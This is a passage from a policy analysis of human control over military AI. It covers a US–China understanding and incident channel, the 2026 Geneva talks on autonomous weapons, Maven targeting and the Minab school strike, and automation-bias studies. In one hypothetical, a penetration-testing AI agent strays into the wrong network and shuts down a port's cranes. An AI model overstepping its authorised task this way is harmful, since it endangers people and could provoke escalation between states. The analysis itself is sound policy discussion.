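Xi's wording is broader than Bessent's because it applies to all AI, civilian as well as military. But it is also weaker, because humans can control a technology without approving its actions. A state that could switch its weapons off might reasonably call them "under human control" while they chose targets by themselves.

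China's silence about military decisions is not a denial. Xinhua's September readout also left out the incident channel, although the White House announced it as a joint decision. China may prefer to state general principles in its readouts and leave the details to officials, or the United States may announce as settled what China considers still under discussion. The Lima meeting lends some support to the second explanation, because China included the commitment in its own summary of that meeting.

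American documentation is also sparse. On the day of the meeting, the White House issued a release titled *ICYMI* (2026) to publicise a Fox News interview that Trump had given in Shenzhen, but it does not seem to have followed with a fact sheet like September's. Bessent's interview is therefore the main evidence for the military understanding. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

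Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their known unfinished business is on trade, including cuts to import duties and a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has publicly put military AI on the agenda. However, the two governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for what they call a "relationship of strategic stability", which could include a sentence on military decisions. If both governments published that sentence, it would be stronger evidence of an agreement than anything Bessent has said, because each would have made the promise in public.

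### Why the two sides could agree

Neither government has much reason to want an automated nuclear launch. Waiting for a person's approval takes only a few minutes, and a mistaken launch could lead to the destruction of the state's own cities. Both countries have missile submarines at sea, so they can still retaliate if they wait. China may have a little more to fear from waiting, since it argues that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but it would suffer just as badly from a false alarm.

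Even without an agreement, states in this position would keep a person in charge of the decision, but they can still gain from promising to do so. If American planners suspected that China had automated its retaliation, they might put their own forces on higher alert, and Chinese planners might respond in kind. A promise by both leaders makes that suspicion less likely. It also gives officials on each side an argument against a general who proposes automating the decision.

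The Shenzhen understanding goes beyond nuclear weapons but requires little of either side. It has no definitions, so each government can judge its own compliance. It has no inspections, so neither government has to show its command systems to a rival. Coe and Vaynman attribute many failed arms agreements to the risk of such exposure. The understanding also has no penalties, so a state that breaks it risks only its reputation and its rival's response.

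These features also limit what the understanding can achieve. If the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone will not change their behaviour, and without inspections each would have to rely on its spies to catch the other cheating. In an assurance game, a promise might be enough. A public commitment from Xi might raise an American planner's estimate of the chance that China will comply from 60 to 70 percent, just above the two-thirds needed in the earlier example. Bessent's report of a private commitment should raise it by less, because Xi would lose less by breaking a promise he has not made in public.

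### Whether the agreement stands apart from competition

Bessent said that an agreement that no major operation should begin without a person has "nothing to do with competition," in answer to the objection that two states competing for supremacy in AI will not hold back their own machines. He has a point, because a limit on action does not require either state to slow its research. They can compete to build the better system and still agree on who gives the order to use it.

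That week's tighter chip restrictions are consistent with this argument. On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The United States was restricting China's AI development while asking it to accept limits on what its weapons could do. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting still went ahead and the mood was friendly.

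The restrictions could still weaken the agreement indirectly. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, and American policy aims to keep it behind. A Chinese commander with weaker AI might let it act without waiting for approval, taking a gamble like the weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This is a guess about how commanders would respond.

Trump regards limits on AI as a handicap in the race with China, which is harder to reconcile with Bessent's argument that this limit is not one. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

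Both can be right if the agreement forbids nothing that the United States wants to do. The wording about launching major operations nearly meets this condition, since armies plan these operations slowly and lose little by waiting for a leader's order. The wording "any military decisions" does not meet it, because it would include missile defence, where each side would have to worry that the other had secretly stopped waiting for human permission. Bessent's argument therefore works only for a narrow agreement.

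This may matter first for cyberattacks. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models that attackers were already using. If the Chinese military let an AI agent break into an American network by itself, it would violate a rule about "any military decisions". It would violate a rule about launching major military operations only if the break-in counted as one, and neither government has said whether it would.

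The two leaders also disagree about limits on AI in general. Xi called in July for shared rules and technical standards, while Trump opposes global regulation and has accepted only minimum guardrails, which he has not defined. They may disagree less in practice than in their speeches, since neither country has accepted a binding limit in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

### What an incident channel can do

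The September channel is an easier kind of agreement because it doesn't require either side to give up a weapon or wait for approval. Some people have compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but Berkowitz reported that nobody had made clear which incidents were serious enough for an alert or what one government would have to tell the other. The two governments also don't seem to have said who will staff the line, how quickly the other side must answer, or whether a state that sends an alert must then do anything about the cause. In November, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

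A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows what these missing terms could look like. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. An equivalent for AI might require a government to alert the other country whenever it learns that an AI system has attacked a network there without orders, and to help shut the system down.

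Such a channel would be useful if, for example, an American company sent an AI agent to test a client's computer security, and the agent got into the wrong network and shut down the cranes at a Chinese port. Chinese officers would see that the attack came from the United States, but not whether anyone had ordered it. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University has warned that rivals who deeply mistrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If an American official called within the hour, explained the error and named the machines involved, the Chinese officers would have a reason to wait and a way to check the story.

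A permission rule can't do this, because it is meant to prevent an action and does nothing once the action has happened. The military rule that Bessent described would not have applied to the company's agent anyway. An alert channel can deal with accidents by companies, attacks by criminals who downloaded an open-weight model, and mistakes that a person approved. It also doesn't require the two governments to settle in advance which actions are consequential, or to inspect each other's systems. This makes a channel much easier to accept, which is probably why the two sides could agree on one first.

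But a channel prevents nothing by itself. The government has to know about the incident, which it may not if a company hides its mistake. It also has to be willing to admit the failure to a rival, despite the same fear of revealing weaknesses that keeps inspectors out. The rival then has to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

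A channel could also help sustain a permission rule by clearing up false alarms. If explanations over the channel halved the 10 percent false-alarm rate in the earlier example, the required chance of detection would fall from 46 percent to 43 percent. However, a state that had broken the rule could use the same channel to call its violation an accident. If its rival believed one such excuse in four, a 50 percent chance of being caught would fall to about 38 percent, and the state would again gain by cheating. The channel therefore helps only if the state receiving an explanation can check it.

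## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

In the week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. States have discussed these weapons there since 2014, and no other talks have come as close to a written international rule on human control of AI in war. At the end of the week, the states promised to draft a text by 2028 but did not agree that it would be binding.

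### A forum in which every member has a veto

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention contains mostly general provisions, and its limits on particular weapons are in separate protocols, each of which binds only the states that accept it. For example, the protocol on blinding laser weapons had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. States adopted that protocol in 1995, before any army had used such lasers in war, which makes it a natural precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

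The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single party objects. Under most treaties, a state that dislikes a new rule can only stay out of it. Here it can also stop the other 127 from writing the rule in the convention's name. This reassures military powers that a majority cannot outvote them, and it helps to explain why the United States, Russia, China and India all belong. But it also makes agreements rare. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian, notes that the forum has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (It did produce a protocol in 2003 on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.)

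### Twelve years to an agreed text

Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them and works by consensus. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including one that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. A push for a treaty failed at the convention's Review Conference in 2021. In *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, Kahn (2021) listed the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents.

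In 2023 the parties gave the group a more modest task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" within three years, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days in that time. At its second session in 2024 the chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft, which he kept revising until the end. The group officially adopted the final version on 4 September 2026. Delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September, but the chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline while keeping its official date.

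Delegates spent much of that time debating single words. One dispute was whether to define an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" a target or one that can "identify, select and engage" it. The longer definition covers fewer weapons. If an officer has programmed in what an enemy tank looks like, a government could argue that the officer identified the target, so the weapon is not autonomous. The chair restored "identify" in December 2025 but added a sentence to close this loophole, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains.

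### Which weapons the text covers

The September text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the time.

United Nations transcripts show that In den Bosch explained his reading of this paragraph before the group adopted it. He said the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He also distinguished a group of targets that people have picked out, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the system makes its own choice. The description would cover a drone that can search a valley for any launcher, probably even when an officer used it on marked targets. It would not cover a drone that can only hit six launchers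 an officer has marked on a map.

When Palayer and Bruun wrote, states had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. States now have a working definition, although the text allows them to change it later.

### What human judgement and control would require

The fullest account of the human role is in the chair's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. The draft did not define the phrase, but it listed measures that states should take:

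- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, including by learning as it operates
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself
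- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The term "context-appropriate" lets the amount of human control vary. A ship's gun that shoots at missiles over open sea plausibly needs less supervision than a drone over a town.

The December draft requires human permission to start a mission, but not for each attack. Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to destroy radar vehicles in an empty stretch of desert, and the drones shut themselves down after two hours. The commander has considered the law and set these limits, which the drones cannot change. This would satisfy the draft, although nobody approves any of the strikes and nobody may be watching. The draft would also let a drone continue after losing contact with its operator, provided it had a timer.

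Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

An earlier, stricter draft from November 2024 would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the wording was that such control "is needed" and that states "should" ensure it. By September 2026 delegates were speaking of "control and human judgment". The new word order may matter because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control", and a government could argue that software may do the controlling as long as a person exercises judgement somewhere.

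### What the text would prohibit, and what it lost

The December draft prohibited three things: using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law of war), using autonomous weapons when nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as that law requires, and using them to attack civilians. Each prohibition follows from existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asked the group to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The group did not, and the ICRC later complained that the experts had only confirmed general principles of the law of war.

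States weakened even these elements before reaching consensus. The table compares the December draft with the adopted text, drawing on accounts from Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the Red Cross, the chair and 日本時事新聞.

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | States "shall refrain" | Removed |
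| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" | Removed |
| Permitted targets | Military objects | Limit removed by July |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, or self-deactivation | Where feasible |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular the law of war | The law of war only |

The first item was lost because delegations could not reach consensus on its verb. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, records in den Bosch's explanation that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. But "should" might have weakened duties that states already have, so he removed the paragraph. Austria and Brazil regretted this but did not block the text.

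The last change in the table matters outside war. The law of war lets soldiers kill enemy fighters who have not surrendered, but human rights law lets police kill only as a last resort. A text confined to the law of war would do little to restrict a government that gives autonomous weapons to its police or border guards.

States had also made some gains since December, but these did not last. By July, a paragraph in the draft required the weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, was still trying to save the disputed terms in that paragraph by clarifying them. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version mentions none of the four qualities, and names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on cuts.

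That same day Switzerland had called the draft a minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil had called further dilution untenable. Both accepted the diluted text a day later. A state that wants a rule has little leverage in this forum because it can only threaten to leave everyone without a text, an outcome its opponents can accept.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the September text. Most states wanted to negotiate a treaty. In the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee on 29 October, 163 states had voted for a resolution calling on the convention's parties to move to negotiations. Five voted against it (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus), and nine abstained, including China. The General Assembly decides by majority, but such a resolution is not legally binding.

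The 163 votes overstate the support for a binding treaty, because a state could vote for negotiations without committing to the result. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, or 55 percent of its membership. Jurist reports that during the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This is still a large majority by the standards of arms control.

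The states came with very different plans.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Two-year plan in the conference's documents | New protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| **Adopted** | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

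A committee led by Peru's ambassador handled the talks on autonomous weapons, which came to focus on the two-year plan. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed the plan early in the week.

Russia obstructed the conference from the first day. It blocked the agenda in what Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes as a dispute over observers' rights. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Russia also argued that the law of war already applies to these weapons and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.

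Løvold describes how the wording weakened over the last two days. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, a compromise proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. The majority then dropped the presumption that the result would be a protocol. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

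These meetings were closed. Løvold's account of them is not neutral, because he writes for a publication of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. The official document doesn't name the states that objected, but the final wording fits his account, and the Guardian also attributed the failure to Russian objections.

Under the adopted mandate, the expert group must develop, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group must also recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. It will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the parties that November, and the group must report in 2028.

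### Collapse or progress

Bot Mutiny, following the Guardian, declared in its headline that the talks had collapsed. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, complained that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

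Optimists can point to the group's new mandate, which is to write an instrument, whereas its last was to collect elements for one. The group has two years instead of three, and the United States had wanted five. The parties also endorsed the September text, so the group doesn't have to start again. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026), written before the conference, warned that a "ban or bust" view of success can hide how much states already agree on.

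However, the need for consensus is still the main obstacle. It applies both to the group's recommendation on legal status and to the parties' decision to adopt it. A government that would not accept the word "negotiate" in 2026 has no evident reason to accept a protocol in 2028. The most likely result is a non-binding text, perhaps a useful one, that explains how existing law applies. This is close to what the United States asked for, and it would arrive sooner than the United States proposed.

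### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a treaty point out that the law of war already covers every weapon. An attack that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is illegal whether a person or a machine carries it out. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for additional limits and that autonomous weapons could even reduce the harm war does. The United States also argued that autonomous functions can make attacks safer for civilians. It prefers a non-binding text because states can apply it without waiting for ratification and revise it as the technology changes.

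They also argue that limits would bind only law-abiding states. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* describes governments that want to restrict military AI without giving an advantage to a less conscientious enemy. Japan's dangerous neighbours illustrate this concern. North Korea and Russia voted against the October resolution and China abstained, so a protocol might restrict Japan but not them.

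The two arguments are hard to reconcile. A treaty that only repeated existing law would place no new limits on a law-abiding army, so it could not give an enemy an advantage. If a treaty would put that army at a disadvantage, it must forbid something that existing law allows. The underlying disagreement is therefore about whether existing law allows anything it should forbid.

One of the two main arguments that supporters of a treaty make is that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility. In den Bosch summarised the argument in remarks reported by ThePrint, saying that the law of war places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. Suppose a commander sends out a weapon that has passed its tests, and it kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander's state may owe compensation. But the commander did not intend the killing, and the engineers knew nothing about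 the mission, so a court may be unable to convict anyone. The September text rightly affirms that responsibility cannot pass to machines, but that doesn't settle which person is responsible.

A rule that a person must approve each target would identify someone to hold responsible. But that person could become a scapegoat if they had only eight seconds to decide and a screen full of alerts. To assign responsibility fairly, a new rule would have to give the approver enough time and information to refuse, which the September text does not require.

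The other candidate is weapons that target people. The Red Cross points out that a tank or a warship is always a military object, while a person's status can change in a moment. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and the Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat without a risk that a machine would get this wrong. A civilian bus can also change status if it carries troops in the morning and commuters in the afternoon. The case for a new rule is strong here because existing law applies to each attack separately, but this type of weapon is likely to make the same mistake repeatedly. The case is much weaker for a system that shoots down missiles, where existing law and good testing may well be enough.

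### Leaving the consensus forum

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will now have to negotiate outside the convention. States have done this twice before. In 1996 the convention's parties tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada invited willing states to write their own ban, which they finished in under a year. After talks on cluster munitions stalled in 2006, Norway did the same, and states adopted a ban in 2008. About 160 states now belong to the landmine treaty and about 110 to the cluster munitions treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither.

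The landmine treaty is a fairly close precedent because it resembles a permission rule, in that a mine's legality depends on whether a human decides to set it off. The treaty bans mines that explode because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", but allows mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. The Red Cross borrowed this language for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

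These treaties had some effect on states that stayed out. In 2014 the United States gave up anti-personnel mines everywhere except the Korean peninsula. But it dropped that limit in 2020, restored it in 2022, and supplied such mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia has laid them across Ukraine, and both sides in that war have used cluster munitions. Members of the landmine treaty then came under competitive pressure too. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, left it between December 2025 and February 2026. Their withdrawals suggest that a ban without the major powers holds best among states that do not expect to fight a major power.

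A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would face two further difficulties. First, armies regarded mines as useful but seldom decisive, whereas many now expect autonomy to decide battles. Second, compliance would be harder to check. An inspector can often tell from a mine's fuse whether a victim would set it off, and states can destroy their stockpiles in front of witnesses. But whether a drone needs human permission to attack may depend on software that its owner can change overnight.

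A separate treaty could still be worth having. It could keep autonomous weapons out of most of the world's armies and police forces, and manufacturers that wanted to sell to its members would have to build compliant versions. But it would do little about the rivalry between the United States, China and Russia, where the pressure to remove human approval is probably greatest. States such as Japan, which has insisted that countries with advanced technology take part, might also not join.

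Supporters of a treaty could draft the strongest text they can in Geneva, with the major powers in the room, and take it to the General Assembly if one of those powers blocks it in 2028. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 came about this way. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus, and within days the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Russia has never joined the treaty and the United States has never ratified it, but China, which abstained in the vote, joined in 2020.

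## Human approval at speed in recent wars

While diplomats in Geneva debated what human control of weapons should mean, the United States was fighting a war under its own rule that a person must approve each target. American forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and, with the help of a targeting system called Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One of that day's missiles, almost certainly American, hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Human approval is under a different pressure in the war in Ukraine, where jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator.

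### What Maven does and where a person approves

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications in a single picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders pick a target on the screen, the software proposes a unit, route and weapon, and the commanders order the strike from the same program. Maven can also list targets of a chosen kind, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. After an attack, it can turn the damage reports into a new target list within minutes.

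Maven has included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024, although the military began replacing Claude this year in a dispute over Anthropic's limits on its use. Accounts of what Claude did differ. Klare says the combined system generated target lists, while Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says Claude scanned and summarised documents. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that, during planning for the war, Maven suggested targets, ranked them by priority and supplied their coordinates.

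With Maven, people decide whether to attack, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Under the usual American procedure, someone nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. For fixed sites chosen in advance, reviewers look at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Albergotti. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, promised that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

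### How long an approver could have had

One person who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. With more approvers, the time per target would rise proportionally, provided that each target needs only one approval.

| Pace | 1 approver | 10 approvers | 50 approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours (first day in Iran) | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
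| 13,000 in 38 days (Iran campaign) | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 1,000 in one hour (a goal for Maven) | 3.6 seconds | 36 seconds | 3 minutes |

The last row comes from a 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The study described the "ultimate goal" as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, as quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Not all of those decisions would be strikes. The table also assumes that approvers work 24 hours a day. If 50 approvers worked 12-hour shifts, they would have 36 minutes per target on the first day instead of 72.

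These figures cannot show how good the review was. The Pentagon has not published how many people approved targets, and commanders may have approved many of them before the war began. An average also doesn't show how officers divided their time among targets. An officer might spend an hour on a bunker next to a hospital and ten seconds on a radar in the desert. Even after an hour of review, an officer may still approve the wrong building because the file is inaccurate.

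The time available also depends on staffing. If it took half an hour to compare new satellite images of a site with old ones and search public maps for it, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, which 42 people on 12-hour shifts could do in a day. The US military could find that many people, but much of Maven's appeal is that it needs fewer. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If those 20 people did nothing but approve targets around the clock, they would have 29 minutes for each at the first day's pace.

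Former officials suspect that the real margins were much smaller. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes will follow, but he gave no figure (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

### What is established about the Minab school

The school building was once part of a naval base belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images studied by the Washington Post show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. On the morning of the attack, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children, but some families were still waiting when the missiles hit.

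The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the people killed in the strike. They include 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian state media have given higher totals.

The evidence that the United States fired the missiles is strong. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school, and neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. A preliminary military inquiry found that the United States was responsible and that officers had created the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). In May, Cooper told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. Trump nevertheless said in June that he didn't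 think "it was us". Investigators had submitted their findings to Cooper's command in April, KEYT reported, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November.

An American military analyst identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, a US official told the Associated Press, but the people developing targets never learned of this. The Pentagon keeps lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the office that was updating them, said the lists were well known to be out of date, and that the updating stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office.

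### What is disputed

The main dispute is whether AI helped put the school on the target list. Klare reports a preliminary assessment that the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision. But he also cites officials who told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled target lists over decades, and he argues that software comparing old and new satellite images could well have spotted the school. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

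These accounts can be reconciled. Analysts could have entered the building in a database as a military site years ago, and Maven could have drawn on that entry in 2026 and given the building a priority. The original mistake would then be human, but the software would have helped turn it into a strike. This seems the most likely explanation, though only the unpublished inquiry could confirm it.

It is also unclear who approved the target and when. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the building was an approved target, labelled as a factory. Three others said that older targets might not have had an updated review because the operation was so fast and large. If so, speed mattered during the preparations for the war rather than in an officer's last 86 seconds.

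In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission said the United States had failed to do "everything feasible" to verify that the school was a military target, according to Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. A commander's approval cannot replace that verification. The mission also found that American forces had aimed at the school building itself, and it called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", as quoted by Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, on the anti-war site Antiwar.com. American officials did not respond to the mission's requests for information.

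Armies made this kind of mistake long before they had Maven. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the targeting databases did not show that the embassy had moved to that address. Several layers of officials reviewed the target and missed the error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied what armies already do.

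### Experiments on accepting a machine's advice

Even an approver with enough time may accept a machine's advice too readily, a tendency known as **automation bias**. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first answer, some received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answers.

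People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants also followed advice more readily when the researchers described its source, human or machine, as highly competent. That finding may be relevant to Minab, where the approver probably trusted an official database. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft.

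In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues made the task more like a drone strike. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, decided whether one of them was an enemy, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random, but most people changed their answer when it disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. These participants were not trained soldiers either.

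Training may not be enough to keep people from following an AI's bad advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors, all trained to use AI, diagnose a set of cases with a language model's help. Doctors who received only correct advice scored 85 percent on average, while those whose advice included some deliberate errors scored 73 percent. All of them were free to ignore the advice. The study was small and medical, but its participants were experts working in their own field.

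Human review can still improve decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. However, when the people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both.

Maven may once have been such a case. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. At those rates, a careful human check would have caught many errors. The figures are old, and the current system may do much better. As it improves, reviewers will find fewer errors, and commanders will find it harder to justify the time the review takes.

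### Jamming and the lost link

Even careful human approval is no help if the weapon cannot receive the person's decision. Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. Both armies jam these signals, and a drone can also lose contact when it drops behind trees or buildings just before it strikes.

One remedy is to let software fly the last stretch. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video, and the drone homes in on it even if the link fails. A person still chooses the target, as with the air-to-air missile described earlier, but cannot call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up alongside.

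Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that drones with autonomous navigation reached their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones under manual control. An army that ordered its drones to turn back whenever they lost contact would give up most of the hits that autonomous navigation makes possible.

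Such guidance has moved well beyond trials. In July 2025 the software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract, although Ukraine was by then building millions of drones. When Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, its security service said that some drones that lost their signal had used AI to continue along a planned route.

Letting the drone choose its own target is harder. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Air Force Times after the Minab strike that automatic targeting captured fewer than half of the targets because of camouflage. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but together with Bondar's figures it suggests that, as of early 2026, drones in Ukraine were much better at reaching a target that a person had chosen than at finding one themselves.

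An army can sometimes protect the link to the human approver from jamming instead of making the drone autonomous. Both armies fly drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag.

### Whether permission failed or lost its content

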